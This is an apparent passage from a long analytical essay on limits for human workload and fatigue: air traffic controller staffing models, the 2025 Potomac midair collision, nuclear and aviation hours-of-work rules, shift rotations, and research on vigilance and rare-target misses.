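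Limiting how much traffic a controller handles contributes to flight delays in Europe. EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report 2024* put air traffic delays that year at 2.13 minutes per flight, the worst for decades, and their cost to airspace users at about €2.8 billion. Staffing is only one cause of these delays, and the reviewers welcomed a planned delay code that would record when more controllers could have provided more capacity.

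According to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the agency can respond to a staff shortage by reducing traffic, ordering overtime, or both. It has relied increasingly on overtime, which rose from 2.4 percent of controllers' time in 2008 to 7.3 percent in 2025. Overtime keeps the number of aircraft per controller within limits, but it lengthens the controller's week.

### Combining positions

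Late at night a sector may hold only three aircraft. Because controllers are scarce, supervisors then combine positions, giving one controller the work of two or more. They split the positions again when traffic picks up.

Combining positions removes the coordination that splitting them requires. Some controllers at the Washington tower told investigators that they preferred combined positions in light traffic for this reason, and because they could build a bigger picture. The danger is that supervisors may combine positions because they are short of staff, or leave them combined after traffic has picked up again. Aerospace America reports that a 2025 National Academies review raised this concern about short-staffed facilities, where one controller may work a combined position when having help would be safer.

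### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet coming in to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates such accidents, took a year to complete its report. The agency's chair gave a congressional committee the full analysis shortly before the report came out (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

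According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), one controller was working both local control, which handles airplanes landing and taking off, and helicopter control. The positions had been combined since 3:40 p.m. and were staffed separately for only about 1 hour and 20 minutes that whole day. The tower's procedures said they should normally be separate on weekdays from 10 a.m. to 9:30 p.m., but the supervisor could combine them after considering factors such as weather, staffing and traffic. The procedures didn't set a number of aircraft at which to split them. The tower had also dropped its rules requiring supervisors to log when and why they combined the positions, and the NTSB couldn't find out why they were combined that afternoon.

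Thirteen minutes before the collision, the controller had ten aircraft on his frequency, five of them helicopters. He later said he felt "a little overwhelmed" around then and thought about asking for a second controller, but a helicopter left and he didn't ask. The count fell to eight, then rose to twelve 90 seconds before the collision. Over the last three minutes, his radio transmissions rose from about 4.5 a minute to about 7.7. He spent 72 of the last 120 seconds, or 60 percent, speaking or listening on the radio. EUROCONTROL's 70 percent threshold covers all recorded tasks, not just the radio, so he was probably close to it or past it. The comparison is rough because EUROCONTROL designed its measure for whole hours and for controllers who work by radar.

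An automatic alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it, but a radio transmission from the helicopter blocked the words "pass behind". He never warned the jet's crew. FAA procedures called for him to issue a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction to climb, descend or turn. Homendy explains that asking a question took less mental effort than composing the alert. The assistant controller, whose job included watching for conflicts, was writing notes about helicopters.

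The tower was below its overall staffing target, but the NTSB found that enough people were on duty that evening and that the combination "was not the result of insufficient staffing". Three certified controllers were on break. The supervisor told investigators that the tower was handling one helicopter at a time, but records show three to five over the previous 20 minutes. He had been supervising for more than two hours, and the NTSB thought his alertness had probably dropped.

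The agency concluded that combining the positions increased the controller's workload and harmed his performance, and that the traffic required separate controllers. With a separate helicopter controller, the helicopter crew "might have received" a better and earlier warning, though no one can know what a second controller would have noticed.

Workload was one of several causes. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first blames the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review it regularly and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The NTSB then cites the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so effectively. After these, it lists the tower team's loss of awareness under the high workload of the combined positions and the lack of a process for assessing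 risk in real time. It also blames the Army for not making sure that pilots understood the errors in their altimeters, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum altitude. A second controller would have given the two crews a better chance that night, but the route would still have led helicopters past the end of a runway.

The NTSB asked the FAA, among other things, to give supervisors a tool for assessing risk, limit how long they can work without relief, and require them to document the reason whenever they combine another position with local control. The documentation requirement would partly restore a record the tower had stopped keeping less than two years before the accident.

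### From traffic to a staffing target

Alert values limit the load at a given moment. To have someone available to open a second position, the FAA has to hire years ahead. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, describes how the agency's traditional model turns traffic into a number of people:

1. For every 15 minutes of the past year, the model estimates how many positions had to be open. It uses the time each task takes a skilled, experienced controller working at a normal pace.
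2. It converts the open positions into eight-hour shifts, allowing for meals, breaks and the maximum time on position, but not for the rules on rest between shifts.
3. It relates the number of shifts each day to that day's traffic and reads off the number for a busy day, one with more traffic than nine days in ten.
4. It multiplies this by an "availability factor", because people have weekends, holidays, sickness and training. The factor was 1.82 at the time of the review.

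A tower that needs 20 controllers on a busy day would therefore need 20 × 1.82 = 36.4 on its staff. The FAA also calculates how many controllers would keep average time on position to five hours a shift, and sets a minimum for small facilities. The largest of the three results is the starting point for the facility's target. If the same tower had 39,000 hours a year on position and each controller worked on position in 208 shifts a year, the five-hour method would give 39,000 ÷ (5 × 208) = 37.5, which rounds up to a target of 38.

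For 2024, the traditional model gave a national target of 12,242 controllers. A second model, which the FAA developed with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), starts from a survey of facility managers and gave a target of 14,633. The reviewers thought the second model probably overestimated the time controllers need for duties away from their positions, and they preferred the traditional one. They also criticised the traditional model because the FAA hadn't updated its task times for at least a decade, and those for towers dated from 2008. The traditional model may also leave too little time for training and other duties, a problem the National Academies had already raised in a 2014 review.

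The reviewers couldn't validate either model. They didn't have the FAA's confidential data on close calls, which might have shown whether facilities that met their targets were safer than those that didn't. Overtime wasn't a useful measure of strain, since even well-staffed facilities used a lot of it.

NATCA (2025) rejected the review, calling the traditional model the root cause of the staffing crisis and saying that the FAA was about 3,800 controllers short. The reviewers had a good answer to the first claim. Between 2013 and 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the people the model called for, and about 30 percent of facilities were more than 10 percent below their targets while another 30 percent were more than 10 percent above. Because the FAA didn't follow the model, the model can't be the main reason for the shortage, and those years provide little evidence about whether its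 targets are high enough.

The FAA's new workforce plan, published in May 2026, sets a target of 12,563 certified controllers. About 11,000 were in place in April, and another 4,000 were in training, including about 1,000 who had been fully certified before moving to a new facility. Cooper reported in *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe* that the earlier target for the same years was 14,633. The FAA would be about 3,600 certified controllers short of the old target but is about 1,600 short of the new one, so the change in calculation removed more than half of the gap.

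The FAA cut the availability factor from 2.14 to 1.87, which it calls a more accurate estimate of the time controllers are available for duty. If the entire staffing target scaled with the factor, this change alone would lower the target from 14,633 to about 12,800. The new factor is slightly higher than the 1.82 in the model the National Academies preferred, which gives the agency some support. According to FLYING, NATCA had no part in developing the plan and disputes the new model.

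Under the plan, the FAA also aims to get more work from each shift. Controllers spent an average of 4.01 hours on position in an eight-hour shift in 2025, down from 4.68 in 2008. The FAA wants more than five and says better scheduling could achieve this, which would in effect make up the shortfall. But in the traditional model, five hours is an annual average that controllers should not exceed. According to the plan, controllers are available but not on position for 2.3 hours of each shift, in addition to an hour for lunch and breaks. Some of that time is surely wasted, because local managers still make the schedules by hand. But some of it is a reserve that lets a supervisor open another position when helicopters start arriving. The supervisor in Washington didn't use that reserve, but without it he couldn't have opened another position.

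### What the counts leave out

A count of aircraft, or of seconds per aircraft, is an average, so it doesn't show how demanding the hardest moments are. Flynn and colleagues plotted workload against traffic for 14 sectors that the Maastricht control centre handles. The same number of flights could produce quite different workloads, depending on how complex the traffic was. CAPAN's standard procedure fits a curve through all of these points and sets capacity where the curve crosses 70 percent workload, so easy hours count as much as difficult ones. The curve gave a higher capacity than the declared one in 9 of the 12 sectors for which they had a declared figure. In one sector, it gave 49 flights an hour, compared with a declared capacity of 33.

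They made the estimate deliberately pessimistic by discarding the easier half of the points and refitting the curve, which lowered it in one sector from 49 flights to 42. This is a sensible correction for a safety limit, and an AI reviewer's employer could apply it as easily by basing the size of the queue on the difficult cases. The corrected limit still doesn't account for calls that arrive together. In Washington, an airliner and a military helicopter called the tower at the same moment, and the airliner had to call three times before it got an answer. The controller was talking to it when the helicopter collided with another aircraft.

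These methods also set no minimum workload. EUROCONTROL calls ten minutes of work or less in an hour a "very light load", and its method does not treat this as a problem, although people watching for rare events notice fewer of them as the quiet time goes on. Controllers are usually given enough to do by combining positions, but a supervisor must then notice when traffic picks up again.

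## Limits on working hours and minimum rest

A controller can be too tired to handle a sector even when its traffic is well under the limit. Overtime, which the FAA uses to keep enough positions open, makes such fatigue more likely. Nuclear and aviation regulators therefore also limit how long people may work and how soon an employer may call them back to work.

### How lost sleep impairs people

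People on a night shift can be long awake, short of sleep from recent days and working against their body clock, all at the same time. The body clock's natural cycle is slightly longer than 24 hours, so people adapt better to start times that move later each day than to ones that move earlier.

Researchers have often measured the effect of long waking hours against that of alcohol, because drunk driving already has a legal limit that most people accept. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, reported that moderate fatigue impaired people more than an illegal level of alcohol did.

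In another experiment, 39 people who worked in transport or the army stayed awake for 28 hours and took tests at regular intervals of skills including reaction time, memory, reasoning and watching a clock for rare signals. They also took the tests after measured doses of alcohol, up to a blood concentration of about 0.1 percent. According to *Fatigue*, an editorial by the researchers, the participants got up at about 6 a.m. and, after 17 to 19 hours awake, did at least as badly as they did at 0.05 percent, the limit for drivers in many countries.

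These comparisons are less exact than they sound. *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness* (Falleti, Maruff and colleagues, 2003) criticises earlier studies for not properly accounting for how people improve at a test by repeating it, and for the statistic they used to measure the change in performance. The comparisons also mix the effects of long wakefulness and the body clock, because someone who gets up at 6 a.m. has been awake for 17 to 19 hours between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., when the body clock also makes people sleepy. Sleep researchers can separate the two by having volunteers live on a 20-hour or 28-hour day, which the body clock can't follow. A scientific panel that reported to the FAA in 2024 cites studies of this kind as evidence that people think less clearly and have more lapses of attention when their work schedule doesn't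 match their body clock.

The effects of missed sleep also build up. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the FAA and the controllers' union, cites an experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues in which sleeping only six hours a night for several days reduced people's cognitive performance. People need about eight hours a night on average, according to the letter.

None of this gives regulators an obvious limit to write into law. The editorial asks "How much fatigue is too much?", and there is no equivalent for fatigue of the breath test for alcohol. Regulators limit working hours instead because hours are easier to measure.

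### The US nuclear rule

The hours rule for American nuclear plants is *Work hours*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, which people in the industry call 10 CFR 26.205. It belongs to the same part of the code as the drug and alcohol tests for plant workers. Except under a waiver, an employer may not let a covered person work more than:

- 16 hours in any 24;
- 26 hours in any 48;
- 72 hours in any seven days.

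The person must also have at least 10 hours off between shifts and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. An employer may shorten the 10 hours to eight only when a crew's scheduled move between shifts requires it.

These periods don't restart at midnight or on Monday, so an employer has to keep checking both past and upcoming hours. For the 34-hour break, for example, NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* tells employers to check before each shift that the person has a break scheduled within the next 216 hours, and that they will have had one in the 216 hours before the end of the shift, including any overtime.

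Suppose an operator starts at 6 a.m. on Monday and works every hour that the limits allow.

| Day | Work | Hours | What stops her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 16 | 16 hours in 24 |
| Tuesday | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 10 | 26 hours in 48 |
| Wednesday | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 16 | 16 hours in 24 |
| Thursday | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 10 | 26 hours in 48 |
| Friday | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 16 | 16 hours in 24 |
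| Saturday | 8 a.m. to noon | 4 | 72 hours in seven days |
| Sunday | None | 0 | 72 hours in seven days |

After Monday's 16-hour shift and a 10-hour break, she can work only 10 more hours in the 48-hour window. She then has to wait 12 hours instead of 10, until Monday's hours start to drop out of the window at 6 a.m. on Wednesday. By noon on Saturday she has worked 72 hours, and she can't come back until Monday morning. On three evenings she finishes at 10 p.m., probably after about 17 hours awake, which is roughly when the volunteers did as badly as they did at a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent.

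The three limits and two breaks would let her repeat such a week indefinitely, though no sensible plant would plan it and the rule separately requires employers to schedule work to prevent impairment from fatigue. To deal with tiredness that builds up over weeks, the rule also makes each plant choose one of two controls for all its covered workers. The plant can guarantee a minimum number of days off, averaged over a shift cycle of up to six weeks, or limit each person's hours to a weekly average of 54 over a period of up to six weeks.

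Under the days-off option, the minimum number of days off depends on a person's job and shift length. The last column shows the longest average week that each minimum allows, calculated assuming nobody works longer than a normal shift.

| Shift | Who | Minimum days off a week | Longest average week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | All covered workers | 1 | 48 hours |
| 10 hours | All covered workers | 2 | 50 hours |
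| 12 hours | Operators and some emergency staff | 2.5 | 54 hours |
| 12 hours | Maintenance workers | 2 | 60 hours |
| 12 hours | Security officers | 3 | 48 hours |

The averaging option replaces all of these rows with a single limit, an average of 54 hours a week. A 72-hour week then has to be offset by a 36-hour week or by smaller reductions over several weeks. Plants may temporarily relax either control while a reactor is shut down for maintenance or refueling.

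The effect of the limits depends on what counts as work. Meal breaks and training count, but handover time between shifts doesn't. Phone calls at home don't count unless they total more than about half an hour in one break between shifts. Time when a worker has a real chance to sleep, in a suitable place, doesn't count either, so a 24-hour shift like that of the sleeping advisor at Davis-Besse might still be lawful. The rule counts only work for the plant's operator, so it excludes hours worked at an evening job elsewhere.

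### Who is covered, and the yearly review

The limits apply to people whose mistakes could quickly affect safety, mainly operators, maintenance workers and security officers. In *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* (2016), Dave Lochbaum, who represented the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaigning group, at the public meetings on the rule, explains why the list is so short. He says industry representatives gave the example of an engineer calculating the load on an emergency generator. A tired engineer might get it wrong, but a second engineer has to check the calculation and a third person has to approve it. An operator's mistakes don't go through these checks. By that reasoning, the reviewer at the insurance company would need the limits, because nobody checks her approvals.

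The employer must review once a year how well its control of hours has worked. It must examine the hours and performance of anyone who averaged more than 54 hours a week over a shift cycle or averaging period, anyone who received more than one waiver, and anyone it assessed for fatigue. It must also use the records of hours and waivers to judge whether staffing is adequate in every job the limits cover. It must write down its method and results and correct any problems it finds in controlling hours.

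This duty connects rest to crew size, because a shortage of operators should show up in the records as long weeks and repeated waivers. The 54-hour average also sets a minimum number of people per post. Filling one post for all 168 hours of a week takes at least 168 ÷ 54 = 3.1 people, so three people would exceed the average even if nobody ever took leave or trained. Four could keep within it, though the NRC expects five for a licensed post. However, an employer that reviews its records and decides four people are enough, even if they are tired, doesn't have to hire anyone.

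### From a worker's petition to the averaging option

For years American nuclear plants had only non-binding guidance on working hours, which the NRC sent them in a 1982 letter. The related regulations and licence conditions had no clear definitions or measures of fatigue, and the NRC later admitted that this made them hard to enforce.

On 28 September 1999 Barry Quigley, who worked at a nuclear plant in Illinois, petitioned the NRC for binding limits on working hours. He proposed a maximum of 60 hours a week and 108 hours in any two weeks while a plant was running. Some of the resistance came from the Professional Reactor Operator Society and the electricians' union, which worried that their members would lose overtime pay and pointed out that people might take second jobs to replace it. Scientists also attended the meetings, including Gregory Belenky, who presented research on sleep and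 performance from the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. They persuaded the NRC to add minimum breaks, which Quigley's petition hadn't included.

The NRC published the rule on 31 March 2008, more than eight years after the petition. The rule gave workers the right to say they were too tired to work, without fear of reprisal. According to Lochbaum, the agency had found in 2002 that some plants were forcing tired people to work or firing those who refused.

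In September 2010 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to replace the rule's minimum days off with an average of 54 hours a week over a calendar quarter. It said the days-off requirement was too complicated and inflexible. Over 13 weeks, that average comes to 702 hours, which would in principle allow nine 72-hour weeks in a row. Security officer Erik Erb, supported by 91 colleagues, had already petitioned for fewer compulsory days off for security officers on 12-hour shifts.

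The NRC accepted the average but shortened the period to six weeks, in a change it issued in July 2011 and explained in the Federal Register. It also required plants to move the period forward one week at a time. Otherwise, a plant could schedule 36, 36, 48, 60, 72 and 72 hours in one six-week block and the same weeks in reverse order in the next. Each block averages 54 hours, but the six weeks in the middle average 68, which breaks the limit when the period moves forward each week. The NRC gave 72, 72, 60, 48, 36 and 36 hours as an example of an acceptable schedule.

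Larry Lawson, a reactor operator, objected that the change would increase fatigue. He thought the limits were meant to push companies to hire enough people, and that an easier method would remove that pressure. The NRC replied that its rule was about fatigue and didn't require companies to comply by hiring. Lawson also calculated that a worker could get only one day off in 17, with eight days of work on either side. The NRC agreed that this schedule could cause cumulative fatigue, but thought the risk was low because the average would keep hours down and most plants used regular shift patterns.

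The averaging option relaxed the limit for security officers on 12-hour shifts, raising their longest average week from 48 hours to 54, though the NRC insisted that it wasn't a relaxation. The NRC acknowledged the extra hours and argued that the moving average would make up for them. For maintenance workers on 12-hour shifts the option is stricter, because it lowers their longest average week from 60 hours to 54. UCS supported the option partly because it treated everyone alike. Quigley's petition also used an average of 54 hours a week (108 hours over two weeks), but it would have given employers two weeks to balance a long week, while the rule gives them six.

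### Controllers and the 2-2-1 schedule

The federal limits for American controllers are older and looser. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum hours* (2016), 14 CFR 65.47, lets a tower controller work up to 10 hours in a row, requires at least eight hours of rest before any work beyond 10 hours in 24, and requires 24 hours off at least once every seven days. The NTSB pointed out that this would allow four 10-hour shifts in less than three days. The nuclear limit of 26 hours in 48 would end that run six hours into the third shift. The controllers' union contract at the time was stricter, with a basic week of five eight-hour days.

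The arrangement of those five days causes the trouble. Many controllers who work nights follow a 2-2-1 rotation, with two afternoon shifts, then two day shifts, then one midnight shift. The times below are the NTSB's example. The sleep figures are averages from daily logs kept by 95 volunteers at the Miami control centre for a 1995 FAA study.

| Shift | Hours | Sleep before the shift | Time off afterwards |
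|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 3 p.m. to 11 p.m. | about 8 hours | 15 hours |
| Day 2 | 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. | about 8 hours | 9 hours |
| Day 3 | 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | about 5 hours | 15 hours |
| Day 4 | 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. | about 5 hours | 8 hours |
| Days 4 to 5 | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 2.4 hours | about 80 hours |

Each shift starts earlier than the last, though the body clock adjusts more easily to later starts. The last eight-hour gap also falls in the afternoon and evening, when people who normally sleep at night find it hard to sleep. In return, controllers get a long weekend and only one midnight shift a week. An FAA survey of more than 4,000 controllers in 1999 and 2000 suggests that the schedule was less popular with them than its reputation implies. Short gaps between shifts were the most common complaint among people on the 2-2-1, and 36 percent of respondents said they had fallen asleep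 while driving to or from a midnight shift.

### The Comair crash

Early on 27 August 2006, Comair flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The controller had cleared it for a lighted runway 7,003 feet long, but the pilots lined up on an unlighted runway half as long. The aircraft ran off the end and hit trees, and 49 of the 50 people on board died.

The only controller on duty during the Comair crash had worked from 6:30 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. the day before and come back at 11:30 p.m., the same turnaround as at the end of a 2-2-1 schedule. He had slept for two hours in between. The Associated Press' *Controller during Comair crash had only 2 hours of sleep* (2006) reported that, according to an NTSB member, his nine hours off met the federal minimum of eight.

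It is much less clear whether his tiredness contributed to the crash. The NTSB's letter, sent before the investigation ended, left open whether fatigue had affected him at all. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* attributes the crash to the pilots' failure to use the cues around them to check where they were, and the FAA's panel notes that fatigue was neither a finding nor a cause in the investigation. The controller had given the right instruction and could have caught the mistake only by watching the aircraft after clearing it to take off. The final report's *Recommendations* include telling controllers not to do administrative tasks, such as counting the day's traffic, while aircraft are moving in their area. Researchers later modelled his sleep and body clock and thought he might have noticed the wrong runway if he had been less tired, but they couldn't establish fatigue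 as a cause.

The NTSB had better evidence from four incidents between 2001 and 2006 in which tired controllers themselves made mistakes. At Denver in 2001, a controller who had slept for 60 to 90 minutes during a nine-hour break let a cargo aircraft take off from a runway she knew was closed for construction. The aircraft passed within 32 feet of the lights around the work site. At Chicago in 2006, a controller who had slept for about four hours during a nine-hour break cleared one airliner to cross a runway, forgot about it, and cleared another to take off there less than 15 seconds later. The second airliner's pilots saw the danger and stopped.

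Both rest periods were longer than the regulation required, but travelling home, eating and getting ready for work took up part of each, and the one at Denver came at the wrong time of day. The crash led the NTSB to ask the FAA and the union for longer rest and better shift rotations, although the crash didn't show that short rest had caused any deaths.

### The 2024 panel and the longer break

In December 2023 the FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, asked for an independent review of controllers' schedules. Three sleep scientists, Mark Rosekind, Charles Czeisler and Erin Flynn-Evans, analysed pay records from the first weeks of 2024 and found that the 2-2-1 schedule was still common. In January, 69 percent of midnight shifts began on the same day the controller finished a day shift.

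The records also show that, over ten weeks, 442 shifts began after less than the required eight hours off, 192 of them after less than four. One controller apparently had 50 minutes between two eight-hour shifts. But 99.6 percent of midnight shifts that followed a day shift on the same date met the eight-hour minimum. The panel warned that its analysis was exploratory and that the records don't explain why any breach happened. Still, the data suggest that enforcing the old rule perfectly would have done little for most people on these turnarounds, because their schedules already complied with it.

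The panel urged the FAA to require 10 to 12 hours off before every shift, with the longer breaks before midnight shifts, and to end the 2-2-1 schedule. The same month, in *Updated Fatigue Rules*, Whitaker (2024) ordered managers to start giving controllers, within 90 days, at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift. Flynn-Evans later told Robards, a writer for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, that the panel's proposals were opportunities for the FAA to consider rather than formal recommendations.

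In July, the FAA (2024) and the union agreed to negotiate the next year's schedules with at least 10 hours off between shifts, at least 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, and limits on consecutive overtime assignments. A controller who finishes a day shift at 2 p.m. can't then start a midnight shift until 2 a.m., which rules out the turnaround at the end of the 2-2-1. The FAA didn't announce an end to the rotation itself, and controllers can still go from a late shift to an early one with 10 hours off in between.

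### Airlines, and limits based on data

The rules for airline pilots, in Part 117 of the federal aviation rules, take the body clock into account more than the other two sets do. Part 117 covers passenger flights. Its main unit is the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for work with a flight ahead until the aircraft parks after the last flight.

A pilot's longest permitted duty period depends on when it starts and how many flights it includes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a two-pilot crew with one or two flights may be on duty for 14 hours if it starts at 8 a.m., but only nine hours if it starts at 1 a.m. The nuclear rule allows 16 hours regardless of start time. Pilots must also have 10 hours of rest before duty, including a chance to sleep for eight uninterrupted hours. That requirement addresses the problem at Denver and Chicago, where the break was nominally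 long enough but the controller slept very little.

Other limits address cumulative fatigue. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative limitations* caps flight duty at 60 hours in any 168 hours (7 days) and 190 hours in any 672 hours (28 days). Flight time may not exceed 100 hours in 28 days or 1,000 hours in a year. The 28-day duty cap averages 47.5 hours a week, compared with 54 hours a week over six weeks at a nuclear plant, though the two figures count different things. An airline may not schedule a pilot beyond the cap, and a pilot may not accept such an assignment.

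A fixed limit can be too strict for one schedule and too loose for another, so an airline may exceed the standard limits if the FAA approves its fatigue risk management system. The airline must show that the system protects against fatigue-related accidents at least as well as the standard limits do. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the system to include a policy, training, a way for crews to report fatigue, monitoring of crew fatigue, an incident reporting process, and a performance evaluation.

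An airline that wants to fly a route slightly too long for the standard limits might first predict its pilots' sleep with a mathematical model of sleep and the body clock. It could then have crews record their sleep and take alertness tests on the actual flights, compare the results with those of crews flying within the limits, and change the schedule if the new route's pilots do worse. The approach depends on good data and on the airline's willingness to act on a result that costs it money.

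The FAA has run a system of this kind for its controllers since 2011, alongside the fixed limits. When the panel reviewed it in 2024, the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff had primary responsibility for it, for more than 10,000 controllers. They had at least 30 activities in progress or planned and were producing at least 31 sets of educational materials. The panel couldn't tell what this work had achieved, and noted that counting the materials doesn't show whether anyone read them.

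### Whether the limits work

Longer breaks between shifts very probably lead to more sleep. In the Miami logs, the larger FAA survey and a 2012 NASA study, controllers slept for roughly two and a half to three and a half hours before a midnight shift that followed a day shift. They slept much longer when the break included a whole night. The experiments described earlier suggest that more sleep leads to fewer lapses.

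There is little evidence that the limits themselves prevent errors. The panel asked whether the FAA's fatigue policies worked, but couldn't tell whether anyone had ever evaluated them as a whole. The National Academies review, which lacked data on close calls, couldn't settle the question either. In the NASA study, 18 percent of controllers reported an operational event, such as an error, in the past year, and 56 percent of those thought fatigue had contributed. But tired people can misjudge why they made a mistake, and the survey didn't compare these controllers with others who worked under stricter limits.

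Some direct comparisons even favour the 2-2-1. A 1973 FAA study found that it caused no more stress than five consecutive midnight shifts, and later laboratory work found that people did as well or better on it than on some other schedules. The panel replied that the other schedules in these studies were also tiring, so a good result for the 2-2-1 doesn't show much about how it compares with a well-designed schedule. That seems right, but it also means that nobody has yet shown how much safer the alternatives are.

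Lochbaum believes that the 2008 rule for nuclear plants gives much better protection than the guidance it replaced, though he accepts that nobody can count the accidents it has prevented. He took part in making the rule, so he is well informed about it but also has a stake in it. By his account, worker fatigue didn't cause the accident at Three Mile Island, and the NRC was acting to prevent a potential problem. Unlike the 1982 letter, the rule makes limits enforceable.

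A compulsory break can also come at a bad time. Mark Callahan, who commented on the 2011 change, wrote that a single day off in the middle of a run of night shifts disrupts sleep, and that recovering takes several days. He also said the rule had cut his earnings, which gave him another reason to dislike it, but his complaint fits the panel's view that a stable schedule helps people sleep. Neither a 34-hour break nor a 54-hour average protects that stability. The NRC set his comment aside as outside the scope of the change.

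## Breaks, rotation and attention during a shift

Limits on working hours make it more likely that people start a shift rested. But even a rested person watching for rare events starts to miss more of them within about a quarter of an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Some regulators therefore also limit how long a person may watch without a break.

### Mackworth's clock

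During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how efficiently radar operators worked. His test used no radar but reproduced the long waits for a signal. Volunteers typically spent two hours watching a pointer move around a plain dial in small jumps, about one a second. Roughly a dozen times in half an hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, and the volunteer had to press a button.

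Fewer than one movement in a hundred was a double jump, the signal to watch for. People began to miss more of these signals after 10 to 15 minutes, and after half an hour they had lost about 10 to 15 percent of their efficiency. Performance then stayed low but didn't fall much further. These results suggest that cutting a watch from two hours to one would prevent little of the loss, because most of it happens in the first half hour.

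Short breaks restored performance in Mackworth's experiments. A second monitoring job, such as listening for a phone call, made performance worse, and people often missed a double jump of the clock hand that came soon after another. The RAF made its radar shifts much shorter because of these experiments.

### Boredom or depleted attention

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes psychologists' two main explanations for the vigilance decrement. Underload theory holds that monotonous work leaves people under-stimulated, so their attention lapses. Resource theory holds that attention draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. An employer would want to know which is right, because a bored watcher needs more to do, while a depleted one needs less work or a rest.

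The evidence somewhat favours depletion over boredom as the cause of the decrement. The decrement is steeper when events come faster, although a busier task should be less boring. People also tend to finish these tasks more distressed than they started. Mackworth's finding about the phone also supports depletion, though the same watch could easily both bore people and wear them out.

Inspection work follows a slightly different pattern. Baggage screeners have to search a cluttered X-ray image and make a decision, rather than just wait for a pointer to jump. Over time, they find fewer threats, but they also raise fewer false alarms and work faster. Rubinstein (2020) attributes this to people saving effort by searching more quickly and more readily answering that nothing is there. A manager who judges screeners by speed could easily mistake this for improvement.

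### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have only just started and can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that drew attention to it, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. The miss rate rose from 7 percent to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

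The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with visible cancers, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1 percent of the images the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30 percent). Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed an average of 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the cancers missed in normal work.

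A person can miss more targets because they can't tell them apart as well, or because they have become more reluctant to raise an alarm. Researchers separate the two with a pair of measures:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A positive criterion means the person leans towards answering "nothing there".

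In normal work, the radiologists found 70 percent of the planted cancers and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the healthy cases, which gives a sensitivity of 1.37 and a criterion of +0.16. In the later sitting they found 88 percent and wrongly flagged 27 percent, for a sensitivity of 1.79 and a criterion of −0.28. The change in criterion means they went from leaning slightly against reporting cancer to leaning towards it. Sensitivity differed too, but with only 50 cancers and two very different settings, that difference could be due to chance or to something other than the rarity of cancer.

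A much larger body of experiments suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because they become reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change.

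It is less certain how far this holds at work. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, which constantly reminds them that targets are rare. Few jobs do this, so these experiments may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a possible sign that journals favour striking results. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses, even among novices, though the task may have been too easy to show one. Evans and colleagues avoided constant feedback by telling radiologists that a case was planted only if they tried to report it as abnormal. But their design can't rule out that something else about the research session helped the radiologists. I would treat the effect as real but its size as uncertain.

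People may miss very rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game in which players inspect baggage. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the rarity of each kind of target seems to matter, as well as the rarity of targets overall. One in fifty of the insurance reviewer's approvals might contain some mistake, but only one in ten thousand might contain a forged bank letter, so the reviewer may be more likely to miss the letter.

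### Time limits for controllers and baggage screeners

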